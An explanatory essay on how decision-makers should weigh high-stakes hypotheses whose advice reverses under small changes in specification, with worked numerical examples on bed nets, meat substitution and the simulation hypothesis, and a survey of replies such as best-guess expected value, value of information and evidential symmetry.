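# How agents should weigh hypotheses whose recommendations flip under small changes in specification

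## What it means for a hypothesis to give unstable advice

When an agent doesn't know what its options will lead to, the standard method in decision theory is to list the ways the world might be, give each a probability, and pick the option that does best on average. This works well when each hypothesis clearly favors one option. But some hypotheses with very high stakes give unstable advice, because one way of filling in the details makes an action look excellent and a slightly different way makes it look terrible. An agent that takes such a hypothesis seriously has to decide how much weight to give it, even though it doesn't clearly count for or against any action.

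### Credences and expected differences

A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. If an agent has credence 0.3 that a ticket will pay 100 and credence 0.7 that it will pay nothing, the ticket's expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. Value can be measured in money, lives or anything else the agent cares about, as long as every unit is worth the same.

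A choice between two options depends only on their difference in value. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes this difference as ΔV = V(A1) − V(A2), the amount by which the consequences of act A1 are better than those of act A2. She counts an act as better from the agent's own standpoint when its expected value is higher under the agent's credences at the time of choosing. An agent can often estimate the expected difference, which is the probability-weighted average of ΔV, without estimating either option's total value, because whatever would happen either way cancels out.

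### When the sign depends on the details

Nobody can calculate with a hypothesis in the form in which people usually state it. "The world is overpopulated" and "we live in a computer simulation" are too loose to yield a number. The agent has to supply a specification, meaning the parameters, causal structure and weights that turn the loose statement into one definite version. Write *s* for a specification. Each *s* fixes a definite payoff difference between acting and waiting:

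D(*s*) = V(act, given *s*) − V(wait, given *s*).

Acting is better when D(*s*) is positive, and waiting is better when it is negative. A hypothesis is unstable when D has opposite signs for two specifications so similar that the agent has little reason to prefer one over the other.

Instability matters when D is large on both sides of the point where it changes sign, or when it climbs so steeply there that the agent's ordinary uncertainty about *s* includes both big gains and big losses. A change of sign alone is not enough to cause trouble. If D(*s*) = *s* − 3 and the agent knows only that *s* is somewhere near 3, the agent cannot tell which option is better, but it would lose almost nothing by picking the wrong one.

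A numerical example makes this concrete. An agent can act or wait, and waiting always yields 0. With probability 0.98 the world is ordinary, and acting gains 10. With probability 0.02 an unstable hypothesis holds. It has a favourable version, in which acting gains 10,000, and an unfavourable version, in which acting loses 10,000. Let *q* be the agent's credence in the favourable version, supposing that the hypothesis holds at all. The expected difference between acting and waiting is then

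0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × [10,000*q* − 10,000(1 − *q*)] = 9.8 + 200(2*q* − 1).

| Credence *q* in the favourable version | Contribution of the unstable hypothesis | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +200 | +209.8 |
| 0.53 | +12 | +21.8 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +9.8 |
| 0.4755 | −9.8 | 0 |
| 0.47 | −12 | −2.2 |
| 0 | −200 | −190.2 |

At *q* = 0.50 the two versions offset each other exactly, so the agent should act because of the ordinary gain. At *q* = 0.47 the agent should wait. Each percentage point on *q* moves the total by 4, so a drop of about two and a half points cancels the ordinary gain. Few people could claim to know their credence in a speculative scenario that precisely.

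### Parameters, structure and priors

What makes *q* hard to pin down varies from case to case, and so does what an agent can do about it.

Sometimes the instability comes from one uncertain parameter. Suppose the favourable version holds when the parameter is above 3 and the unfavourable version when it is below. The agent's estimate follows a bell curve centred on 3.00 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so *q* is 0.50. If a revised measurement moves the centre to 2.96, *q* falls to about 0.468 and the expected difference drops to roughly −3. The revision reverses the decision even though it is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, but the agent at least knows what to measure.

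Errors in a model's structure are harder to deal with, because measuring the quantities already in the model more precisely will not reveal what it leaves out. A model may include one causal channel through which acting gains 10,000 and omit another through which it loses 20,000. Adding the missing channel changes the estimated value of acting from +10,000 to −10,000. Philosophers and mathematicians have offered proofs that small structural errors can have this kind of effect, but they disagree about how widely the proofs apply.

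An agent that knows what follows from each version must also assign each one a probability before seeing the evidence. This assignment is its prior, and it can depend on how the agent describes the possibilities. An agent that sees two versions and treats them as equally probable sets *q* at 1/2. Another notices that the unfavourable version comes in two forms, treats all three possibilities as equally probable, and sets *q* at 1/3, which makes its expected difference about −57. The two agents agree on every payoff and have seen the same evidence. Statisticians guard against this by rerunning an analysis under every prior they find plausible and checking whether the conclusion changes. With an unstable hypothesis it does change, and the agent cannot work out what to do next from the check alone.

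### How instability differs from risk and from low probability

Advice is unstable when a small change in a hypothesis's description would change the verdict, whereas risk is how widely outcomes spread under a fixed description. A bet on a fair coin is uncertain but stable. Suppose the running example is changed so that, with probability 0.02, someone tosses a fair coin for the agent, who gains 10,000 on heads and loses 10,000 on tails. The expected difference is +9.8, and both it and the spread of outcomes are the same as at *q* = 0.50. A cautious agent might decline because of that spread, but it would have no reason to suspect that the chance of heads is really 0.47, because the make of the coin and a long record of tosses both support one half. The credence is resilient, which means that further evidence or longer thought would hardly move it. The *q* of an unstable hypothesis is fragile,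 and a good argument heard tomorrow could shift it by ten points.

A hypothesis can be improbable without giving unstable advice. A house fire is unlikely and ruinous, but every version of it favours having insurance, whether the fire starts in the kitchen or the wiring. Pascal's mugging, a philosophical puzzle in which a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration, also depends on the size of the stakes rather than on whether they favour or oppose an action.

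In the running example, lowering the probability of the unstable hypothesis makes the decision more stable. If that probability were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the break-even value of *q* would fall from 0.4755 to about 0.45. Below roughly one in a thousand, acting would be the better choice even if the agent were sure of the unfavourable version. An unstable hypothesis causes trouble when it is probable enough to outweigh the ordinary considerations but too vague to show whether it favours acting. Such a hypothesis can even be nearly certain. Nobody doubts, for example, that saving many lives has some effect on population, but the sign of that effect is still disputed.

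### Malaria nets and population

This population effect is Greaves's own example. The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, has ranked near the top of charity evaluators' lists. Greaves notes that the standard calculation behind the ranking counts the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. It leaves out how those children's survival changes the size of the population and how that change affects everyone else. Together, these effects could well exceed the benefit to the children themselves, so counting them could reverse the ranking. Greaves finds serious arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them.

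How much saving a child's life adds to the population depends on where the child lives and the period considered. In *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, Roodman (2014) reviewed historical, cross-country and household studies. He concluded that where families have been converging on two children or fewer, parents avert about one birth for each child's life saved, so population hardly changes. In places such as Niger and Mali, where couples appear not to limit births much, he found it more plausible that each life saved averts a half or a third of a birth, which adds a half or two thirds of a person in the short term. Roodman calls the evidence fragmentary, and he expects those countries to join the general decline in fertility eventually.

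The time span matters as well. In *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020) compared regions of 35 sub-Saharan countries as nets arrived between 2000 and 2014. They estimate that the campaigns cut a child's chance of dying before the age of five by 11.5% and, unexpectedly, raised fertility by 0.71 children per woman. The rise in births lasted one to three years and then turned into a fall. Some of the rise may have come from women having children earlier rather than having more. An analyst who measures only the first two years would record a population increase, while one who waits for those women to finish childbearing might record none, or a decrease.

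These details could decide the matter, as an invented figure shows. Suppose saving one child is worth 1, and each additional person does 1.75 worth of harm to everybody else combined. If averted births offset half of each life saved, the net value is 1 − 0.5 × 1.75, or about +0.13. If they offset a third, it is about −0.17. Nothing in Roodman's review supports a harm that large, and anyone who thinks extra people benefit others would replace it with a benefit. But Roodman gives both offsets for the same group of countries, and switching between them changes the sign of the result.

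### Eating less beef

Many people who want to reduce harm to animals or to the climate start by giving up beef. Whether this helps animals depends on what they eat instead. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Small animal replacement problem* (2018) describes the worry that a diet meant to reduce harm may increase it if people replace larger animals with smaller ones. Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact* (2024) reports that a cow yields about 360 kilograms of meat and a chicken about 1.7. Suppose people give up one cow's worth of beef and replace a share *r* of it, by weight, with chicken. The number of animals killed then changes by 212*r* − 1, which is positive when *r* is above 0.0047, so more animals die than before if chicken replaces more than about half of one per cent of the beef.

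Counting every animal equally is also a choice of specification. If one cow's life counted as much as fifty chickens' lives, the crossing would move to about 24%. Farm conditions push the other way, because nearly all chickens live in factory farms and Our World in Data judges that an average chicken probably has a much worse life than an average cow. The climate comparison is more stable, since swapping beef for chicken cuts a meal's carbon footprint by around 80%.

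The evidence on how much substitution happens is mixed. Martin Gould reports in *Five insights from farm animal economics* (2025) that when the Danish municipality of Aarhus tested a tax resembling a carbon tax on livestock in 2022, beef purchases fell by 40% while demand for chicken and pork rose. The Environmental Law Institute's *A Tax on Meat?* cites an estimate that a 1% rise in the price of beef in the United States would lead to at least 12 million more chickens a year. By contrast, Faunalytics' *Quantifying The Small Body Problem*, a meta-analysis of campaigns to persuade people to consume fewer animal products, found no overall shift towards small animals, although some campaigns did produce one. The researchers had too few comparable studies to say which kinds of campaign carry the risk.

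Attempts to predict the effects of a meat tax show this instability most clearly. Ren Springlea, writing for the research group Animal Ask, took nine scenarios from six published economic models and estimated how each would affect animals in the United Kingdom, measured in animal-years (the number of animals consumed multiplied by their average lifespan). Five scenarios reduced consumption by 2.28 to 18.4 million animal-years annually, while four increased it by 1.55 to 15.0 million.

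Some of the scenarios that disagree are very similar. One research team modelled a British food tax in 2013 and repeated much the same analysis with newer data in 2016; the tax helps animals in the earlier version but harms them in the later one. In another team's study, a tax on all meat harms animals, but a tax on all animal products helps them. Springlea compares the models to "something like a chaotic system" and advises animal advocates to campaign for something else. This advice is based on the lack of any visible pattern in only nine results. The economists Springlea interviewed did expect a flat tax that leaves the relative prices of meats unchanged to avoid the problem.

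### Living in a simulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if civilisations like ours go on to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, then we are probably in one. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, reads Bostrom as putting the odds at about one to two. The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argued that decisions should rest on a weighted average over the worlds one might inhabit, so even a modest chance of being simulated should affect what one does.

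How the simulation hypothesis should affect our behavior depends on who runs the simulation and why. If simulators switch off worlds whose inhabitants become too confident that they are simulated, people who want to survive should discourage the idea. But Hanson adds that many people in the simulators' real history may have taken the idea seriously, in which case it could be a problem if too few people in the simulation did. Physicists have proposed experiments to test whether our universe is a simulation, and Greene warns against running them without first weighing the danger. Simulators who want to learn how their own past might have gone would have little use for a world that had discovered it was simulated, and might end it. A small change in the simulators' motives reverses the advice, because simulators who wonder whether they too are simulated might want to see that discovery and end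 the worlds that fail to make it.

A more careful calculation does not remove the difficulty. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, compares work aimed at the far future with help for beings alive now. If most copies of us live in short simulations, near-term help happens many times over and far-future plans mostly come to nothing. Tomasik's formula puts the ratio of far-future to near-term value at roughly T × D / F. T is the extra importance of influencing future digital minds, D is a discount for the difficulty of steering distant events, and F is the share of future computation used to simulate planets at about our stage.

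Tomasik's rough inputs (T = 10,000, D = 0.001, F = 0.000001) favour the far future by ten million to one. But he also allows that T could be close to 1 if most simulations serve science. With T = 1 and F = 0.01, near-term help wins by ten to one. This increase in F is large in itself but small compared with Tomasik's uncertainty, since he thinks F might be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵. He says that on many questions about the far future, he is about 53% confident of doing good rather than harm. In the running example, a *q* of 0.53 gives +21.8, while the complementary value, 0.47, gives −2.2.

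### Five answers

Writers have proposed five main ways to weigh an unstable hypothesis. An agent can settle on its best-guess credences, act on the expected difference between the options that those credences imply, and investigate further wherever the credences are fragile. It can treat the opposite versions as equally likely, so that they cancel and it can decide on ordinary considerations. It can treat an extreme, poorly supported estimate as mostly noise and shrink it towards what the agent had reason to expect beforehand. It can decline to adopt any single credence, and then either leave the two options unranked or choose based on the consequences whose balance it can judge. Or it can choose the option that does least badly under the worst version it finds plausible.

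## Using the best guess, and investigating where it is fragile

Most decision theorists would say that an unstable hypothesis needs no special rule. The agent should average the payoff difference over all the specifications and act if the result is positive, whether it is unsure about a parameter, a causal structure or a prior.

### Averaging over the versions

On the orthodox view, an agent should not subtract anything from this average because the details are doubtful, though many people feel it should, since the average already includes the doubt. Suppose the agent in the running example finds two ways of weighing the evidence equally plausible, one of which puts *q* at 0.3 and the other at 0.7. The first gives an expected difference of −70.2 and the second gives +89.8. Their average is +9.8, the same as if the agent were sure that *q* was 0.50. The expected difference is linear in *q*,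 so only the average value of *q* matters to the choice. If the agent then deducted 15 points because the advice was unstable, it would count the same doubt twice and turn down an option that it expects to be better.

An agent may still refuse the gamble because its outcomes are so widely spread, but then it would have to refuse the coin toss too.

Greaves attributes this position to a sceptic who doubts that cases like the malaria nets pose any special problem. On this view, a rational person has definite credences about everything relevant, settles on them "by whatever means", and then compares expected values. Two people with the same evidence may reach opposite verdicts, as the agents who set *q* at 1/2 and 1/3 did. Each can still choose on the basis of consequences, and neither has rational grounds for unease. Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right, but she explores alternatives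 because something deeper at least appears to be going on.

The method also depends on its inputs. Extreme estimates based on little evidence tend to overshoot, and some Bayesian conclusions change greatly with a very small change in the prior.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) calls the sceptic's position the Naïve Response. Mogensen compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. On those figures, funding bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation is clearly better, but the figures leave out the disputed effects on population. Private funding of the nets may also have political side effects that are hard to measure. Mogensen argues that summing all this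 up in one exact probability distribution would "radically understate the depth of our uncertainty".

Averaging 0.3 and 0.7 to get 0.5 gives the two views equal weight. Mogensen doubts that the agent has grounds for those weights, or for any other exact weights. He would instead represent the agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, and he considers a rule, maximality, that permits any option unless another beats it under every function in the set.

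### Fragility as a reason to investigate

Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that the sceptic's reply is too glib but wants to keep exact credences. A person can give a best guess and say they are deeply uncertain about it without pretending to know more than they do. Lewis thinks the sceptic overlooks that a best guess can be fragile. When a great deal depends on a fragile guess, the agent has a reason to think further before acting.

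Lewis imagines that he is about to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation when Mogensen stops him and lists all the downstream effects. Lewis thinks it would be unwise to reply that he has no idea what to make of these effects and will assume they add up to nothing, because they might reverse the choice. He could instead think for a few minutes and conclude that, as far as he can tell, the effects balance out. Lewis accepts this as a guess, and thinks he should act on it if he had only those few minutes, or if he had reached the same view after a thousand years of thought. But if he has more time, he thinks it would be a mistake to stop after a few minutes when so much depends on the answer.

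This gives Lewis a new way to draw Greaves's distinction between simple cluelessness, where an act has vast but entirely unpredictable effects, and complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Moving a hand might set off a hurricane or prevent one, and Lewis's credence that it will do either is resilient because he can see in advance that no amount of study would tell him which way to move his hand. His credence about the long-run effect of economic growth is fragile, since he would expect his central estimate to move if he spent an hour, a week or a decade on the question, even if most of his uncertainty remained. Study could help here because there may be regularities in how societies develop, much as physicists can predict that a plane will fly without tracking every molecule of air.

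Lewis therefore recommends choosing what to study by multiplying a question's importance by how much an hour's work would improve the answer. Finding out how many deaths bed nets prevent is easier than finding out whether growth is good in the long run. But the second question affects the total value of a donation so much more that Lewis thinks it deserves more of a donor's time. He calls it "a grave mistake" to work hard on the easier question and settle for a naive guess about the other.

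More thinking can help even when there are no new facts to collect, because someone can have all the relevant facts and not know how to put them together. Lewis therefore prefers the term "value of contemplation" to "value of information".

### What an investigation is worth

The running example shows how large this value can be. At *q* = 0.50 the unstable hypothesis adds nothing to the expected difference, and the agent might conclude that it can ignore the hypothesis altogether. But suppose that before choosing it could learn which version would hold if the hypothesis were true. Half the time it would learn that the favourable version would hold, and it would act, with an expected gain of 209.8. The other half of the time it would learn that the unfavourable version would hold. Acting would then have an expected value of −190.2, so the agent would wait and get 0. Before it learns anything,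 its expected result is

0.5 × 209.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 104.9.

Without the information, the agent acts and has an expected value of 9.8. Learning which version is correct raises that to 104.9, so the information is worth 104.9 − 9.8 = 95.1, nearly ten times the expected value of acting without it.

The value of investigating depends on which question the agent studies. If it learned only whether the hypothesis was true, and nothing about the version, it would gain nothing at *q* = 0.50. Acting gains 10 if the hypothesis is false, and acting and waiting both have an expected value of 0 if it is true. Acting is at least as good either way, so the answer would not change the agent's decision.

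Research rarely settles a question completely. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of perfect information about one input, which is the most any research on it could be worth, from the value of a specific dataset. The same distinction gives fragility a precise meaning. A consistent agent cannot expect its credence to rise or fall on average, because it would then have reason to change the credence now, but it can expect the credence to move in one direction or the other. The table assumes that *q* is now 0.50 and that an investigation would leave it at one of two values, each with probability one half.

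| Where *q* would end up | Value of the investigation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 either way | 0 |
| 0.48 or 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.40 or 0.60 | 15.1 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 45.1 |
| 0 or 1 | 95.1 |

In the second row, the agent acts whatever it learns, because even after bad news *q* is 0.48, still above the break-even value of 0.4755. A fragile credence justifies an investigation only if the credence could move far enough to change what the agent does.

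These figures depend on the same doubtful *q* as the expected difference, but they are less sensitive to it. As *q* goes from 0.40 to 0.60, the expected difference rises from −30.2 to +49.8, changing sign, while the value of learning the version stays between about 76 and 100. An agent that cannot tell whether to act can therefore still be fairly sure that it should find out more, provided that doing so is possible and costs well under 76.

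The two-option example may also understate the benefit of investigating, since it can reveal options the agent had not considered. A donor who came to believe that economic growth mattered most would probably look for the best way to promote growth, and might never return to bed nets.

### Counting what is at stake when the decision changes

Analysts often check a model by changing an input and seeing whether the recommended decision changes. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, compared several such tests on medical decisions. Some tests measured how close an input was to the point where the decision changes, and others measured how likely a change was. None considered how much the patient would lose by keeping the original decision, and this loss is often small. Felli and Hazen concluded that the tests can greatly exaggerate how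 sensitive a decision is. They proposed using the value of perfect information, which equals the probability that the information changes the decision multiplied by the average loss it avoids when it does.

In the running example, that product is 0.5 × 190.2 = 95.1. Now suppose the two versions are worth +500 and −500 instead of +10,000 and −10,000. The probability of a change is still one half, because the unfavourable version still reverses the decision: acting then has an expected value of 9.8 − 10 = −0.2. But learning the version is now worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that asked only whether the decision flips would treat the two cases alike. It would also wrongly compare them with a third case, in which the stakes are 10,000 and *q* is 0.90. There the information would change the decision only one time in ten, yet it is worth 0.1 × 190.2, or about 19.

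In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), Felli and Hazen applied their measure to a published analysis of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the throat. The best option was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected 108 additional weeks of survival, adjusted for quality of life. The original analysts had judged the decision sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen turned the published ranges into probability distributions, simulated the decision many times and found that perfect information about any one of the five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable input to learn about was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the original analysts had not flagged. Perfect information about all the inputs together was worth about six weeks.

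Their method requires a distribution for every input, and here they chose the distributions themselves, based on ranges and informal comments in the earlier paper. Someone who thinks that no exact distribution is justified for an unstable hypothesis will not accept the resulting value of information either. Even so, if the worst mistake would make the outcome only slightly worse, an agent can stop worrying about which version is true, however easily the decision flips.

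### When investigating does not help

The value of perfect information is the most an agent should spend on research, and it depends on which decision is still open. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* evaluated a programme to encourage healthy habits among new university students in Britain. It estimated the value of perfect information at £39 per student for developing and running the programme, but only £1.71 for rolling it out.

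Sometimes resolving one uncertainty doesn't help the agent decide. Suppose the favourable version holds either if bed nets raise the population and a larger population is good, or if they lower it and a larger population is bad. If the agent is evenly split on both questions, *q* is 0.50. Proving that nets raise the population would leave *q* at 0.50, because the agent would still be evenly split on whether a larger population is good. The research would therefore be worth nothing to this decision. If the agent had instead begun 60% confident that a larger population is good, the research would move *q* to 0.60 if it showed that nets raise the population, or to 0.40 if it showed that they lower it, and would be worth 15.1.

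Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, makes a similar point against people who hope to resolve deep uncertainty through research. They may study the tractable parts of a problem and find that the overall sign still depends on the intractable parts. He adds that research has side effects, such as drawing money away from better projects, which can outweigh a very small chance of a useful discovery. Lewis accepts that some questions may be hopeless. If each consideration that reverses the verdict seems to lead to another that reverses it again, without end, he would respond with rough indifference, as he does to hurricanes.

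Deadlines further reduce the value of investigating. Suppose that acting is irreversible and that an investigation takes a year, during which the opportunity may disappear. Acting now is worth 9.8. If the investigation would reveal for certain which version is correct, investigating first is worth 104.9 times the chance that the opportunity survives, so it is better than acting now when that chance is above about 9%. If the investigation would only move *q* to 0.40 or 0.60, investigating first is worth 24.9 times that chance, so the chance must be above about 39%.

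These figures assume that the agent cannot undo the act. If it could withdraw without loss as soon as bad news arrived, it could act today and investigate at the same time. Irreversibility therefore gives the agent a reason to delay only if it expects to learn something in the meantime. When there is nothing more to learn, an irreversible act with an expected gain of 9.8 is as good as a reversible act with the same expected gain. Waiting can also be irreversible. If an agent lets an offer lapse tonight, it has made a final choice without investigating.

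An agent that has run out of time, or has nothing left to study, goes back to its best guess. The economist Phil Trammell, whom Lewis quotes, doubts that such a guess is always worth having. Trammell suggests that on any hard question, people's guesses do no better than chance until they have thought for some length of time, which could be a fraction of a second or thousands of years. If so, an agent that cannot think for that long might as well choose at random straight away.

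### The forecasting record

Lewis thinks forecasting tournaments show that the period is short. In December 2017 the website Good Judgment Open asked whether any European Union member other than Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries involved. A day after the question opened, he put the probability at 10%, mostly because such referendums are rare. None of the 27 scheduled one.

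Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lewis gave 10% to "yes" and 90% to "no", and the answer was "no", so his score was 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The median forecaster on this question did slightly better than Lewis, with 0.019. He thinks he did worse because he left his forecast at 10% as the year ran out.

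One success proves little, as Lewis himself says. The same forecast would have scored 1.62 if a country had called a referendum. His overall record is better evidence. He averaged about 0.23 across all his forecasts, while the median forecaster on the same questions averaged about 0.32. The median score matters more for his argument because it suggests that ordinary forecasters also beat chance, often without much research. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a similar result from a large tournament, in which forecasters were on the correct side of 50% on 75% of days, against 47% for chance.

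Lewis concludes from this that someone who believed the evidence justified no exact probability might have been unable to say whether an even-money bet against a referendum was better than no bet. At a probability of 10%, that bet gains 0.8 on average for each unit staked. Over many such questions, a person who declines to compare the options would pass up money that rough guesses could have earned.

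It is harder to say whether success at geopolitical forecasting carries over to the far future. Questions about referendums resolve within a year or so, and forecasters can usually look up how often similar things have happened. Lewis replies that forecasters need more than past frequencies. In 2019 people tried to predict whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff. They could look up staff turnover, but when the media reported that his position was shaky, they had no data showing whether to move from 10% to 11% or to 67%. They had to judge how far to trust a chain of uncertain inferences, and Lewis thinks that guesses about the distant future require the same skill.

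Some evidence covers longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions concerned national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on the 25-year nuclear forecasts. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 means that forecasters gave every event that happened a higher probability than every event that did not.

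These results are impressive for a 25-year period, but the researchers chose subjects that change slowly, and the scores may be high partly because most of the questions were easy. Evidence on other subjects is scarce. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that past forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to check and rarely included a confidence level.

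Even a perfect record on such questions would leave a gap in Lewis's argument. Forecasters predict what will happen, but an agent choosing between two acts needs to know what difference its choice will make, and nobody observes that difference directly. A historian in 2300 would see a world in which donors had paid for bed nets, and could only estimate what would have happened without them. Forecasters improve partly by seeing their mistakes, which people who guess at long-run effects never get to do.

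DiGiovanni also argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the tournaments don't show that people who decline to give exact forecasts do worse. The tournaments show that exact forecasts beat random ones, but someone who declines to give an exact forecast is not guessing at random. He is willing to grant that very vague forecasters would throw away information about geopolitics, but he says we also have no direct evidence of how much of the forecasters' skill carries over to the far future. Decisions about rare and distant events can also depend on differences in the third decimal place of a probability, and no tournament has shown that forecasters are that accurate.

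The first of these replies is weaker than the second, because a person offered the referendum bet does have to take it or leave it, and the record suggests that those who trust a rough number tend to do better. On precision, Lewis says that his guesswork, however weak, is enough to tip the scales if he has nothing else to go on. But the agent in the running example also has the ordinary gain from acting to consider, and guessing slightly better than chance is enough only when the other considerations are close to balanced. At *q* = 0.50, a method that picked the right version 52% of the time would add nothing to the expected result, and one that was right 53% of the time would add 1.1.

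### Dickens's defence of the best guess

Michael Dickens defended a view close to Lewis's in his August 2026 essay *Reasons to act on your best guess*. He was replying to a later argument of DiGiovanni's about unawareness, which means that an agent has not thought of many of the possible consequences of its acts. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to do good impartially have no non-arbitrary reason to prefer one act to another. Dickens thinks they should act as if they had exact probabilities, even if they never write any down.

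Dickens first argues that unawareness affects everyone. Someone about to eat a sandwich cannot list all the ways it might kill them, or prove that the ones they have missed are improbable, but they eat it anyway. Dickens sees no principled line between this case and the far future. He thinks predictability declines gradually from dice to geopolitics to the distant future, and that past experience still provides some evidence about even the distant future.

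He also argues that people can have good reasons they cannot state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and people updated their beliefs on evidence long before Bayes's theorem appeared in print in 1763. A best guess about a complicated matter might likewise reflect real knowledge. Dickens admits that his guesses can waver as he thinks a problem through. He takes this to mean that further thought is still changing his credence, and he is content to act on whatever credence he has when he decides to stop.

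DiGiovanni's best reply is that such guesses may be unreliable. He grants that if he were forced to name a number, one might seem better than the rest, but this doesn't mean he should believe it rather than suspend judgment. Intuitions sometimes point away from the truth, as when investors are overconfident about the stock market, and they may be especially unreliable about a future nobody has access to. If there are reasons both to trust and to distrust an intuition, and no way to weigh them, it is unclear whether the intuition carries any information at all.

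This reply also weakens Dickens's examples. People have eaten many sandwiches and seen the results, and mathematicians train their intuition on conjectures that someone later proves or refutes. An agent guessing at the sign of a long-run effect has no comparable training, so its guess could be worse than Dickens supposes. But the reply does not show that the guess is worthless, and an agent that has to choose now will not use its evidence better by declining to guess.

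Dickens wrote his essay for a competition that invited criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that the judges shortlisted it from 76 entries but it did not win, and that no entry significantly changed the judges' minds. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so this is better evidence of how firmly they hold their views than of who is right.

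Another of Dickens's arguments does not depend on anybody's skill at guessing. He believes that the consequences nobody has thought of balance in expectation, though he would be surprised if they turned out to balance exactly. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about two hidden piles of weights should not expect either to be heavier. If he is right, an agent can leave those consequences out and decide based on the ones it knows about.

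## Letting opposite versions cancel

Dickens's remark about two hidden piles of weights is an argument from symmetry. Such arguments go further than the advice to use a best guess, because they specify what the guess should be. For every version of an unstable hypothesis that favours acting, the agent can describe another that favours waiting just as strongly. It has no reason to believe one over the other, so it should give them equal credence. Their contributions to the expected difference then cancel, and the agent can ignore the hypothesis when deciding.

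Equally credible opposite versions cancel only if their stakes also match. Suppose a hypothesis has probability *p* and, if it is true, its favourable version has probability *q*. If the favourable version gains *G* and the unfavourable version loses *L*, the hypothesis contributes *p*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*] to the expected difference. In the running example *G* and *L* are both 10,000, so the contribution is zero when *q* is 0.50. If the unfavourable version lost 11,000 instead, the hypothesis would contribute −10 at *q* = 0.50 and the expected difference would be −0.2, so the agent should wait even though it finds the two versions equally credible.

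### Evidential symmetry

Greaves defends the argument as it applies to effects that nobody could foresee. Suppose someone stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. Both then make the rest of their journeys at slightly different times, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly an effect of helping the old woman.

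Some philosophers have hoped that such effects fade with time. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. She also rejects the idea that the actual effects cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the total's average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 80 units after 10,000 effects to about 800 after a million. So helping the old woman probably makes the world much better or much worse in the long run, but nobody can tell which.

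According to Greaves, unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Helping the old woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but for any story in which it does, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. When a person has no more reason to believe one possibility than another, the two are evidentially symmetric, and the Principle of Indifference requires equal credence in them. If every unforeseeable effect has such a counterpart, these effects together contribute exactly zero to the expected difference between the acts, and the agent can decide based on the effects it can foresee.

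### How the agent divides up the possibilities

The philosopher James Lenman, whom Greaves is answering, objects that the Principle of Indifference is false. The usual complaint is that it gives different probabilities when people divide up the possibilities differently, which is how the agents in the running example came to set *q* at 1/2 and 1/3.

The problem is worse with continuous quantities, which often have several natural scales. Suppose an economy doubles in size every 10 to 30 years, and the favourable version of a hypothesis holds if doubling takes more than 20. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over the doubling time sets *q* at 0.50 and acts. A second agent measures the same growth in doublings per century, so the range is 3⅓ to 10 and the favourable version holds if there are fewer than five. It spreads its credence evenly over that scale and sets *q* at 0.25. Its expected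 difference is −90.2, so it waits.

Greaves accepts that the principle fails if people apply it to every way of dividing the possibilities, but thinks some restricted form of it must be true. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a credence of 1/2. Medical statisticians also commonly start from a "flat" prior, which spreads credence evenly before any evidence. A person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's estimate, based on a test, of how likely they are to have a disease. Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction, and relies on the intuition that the principle clearly holds in the stories about the dictator.

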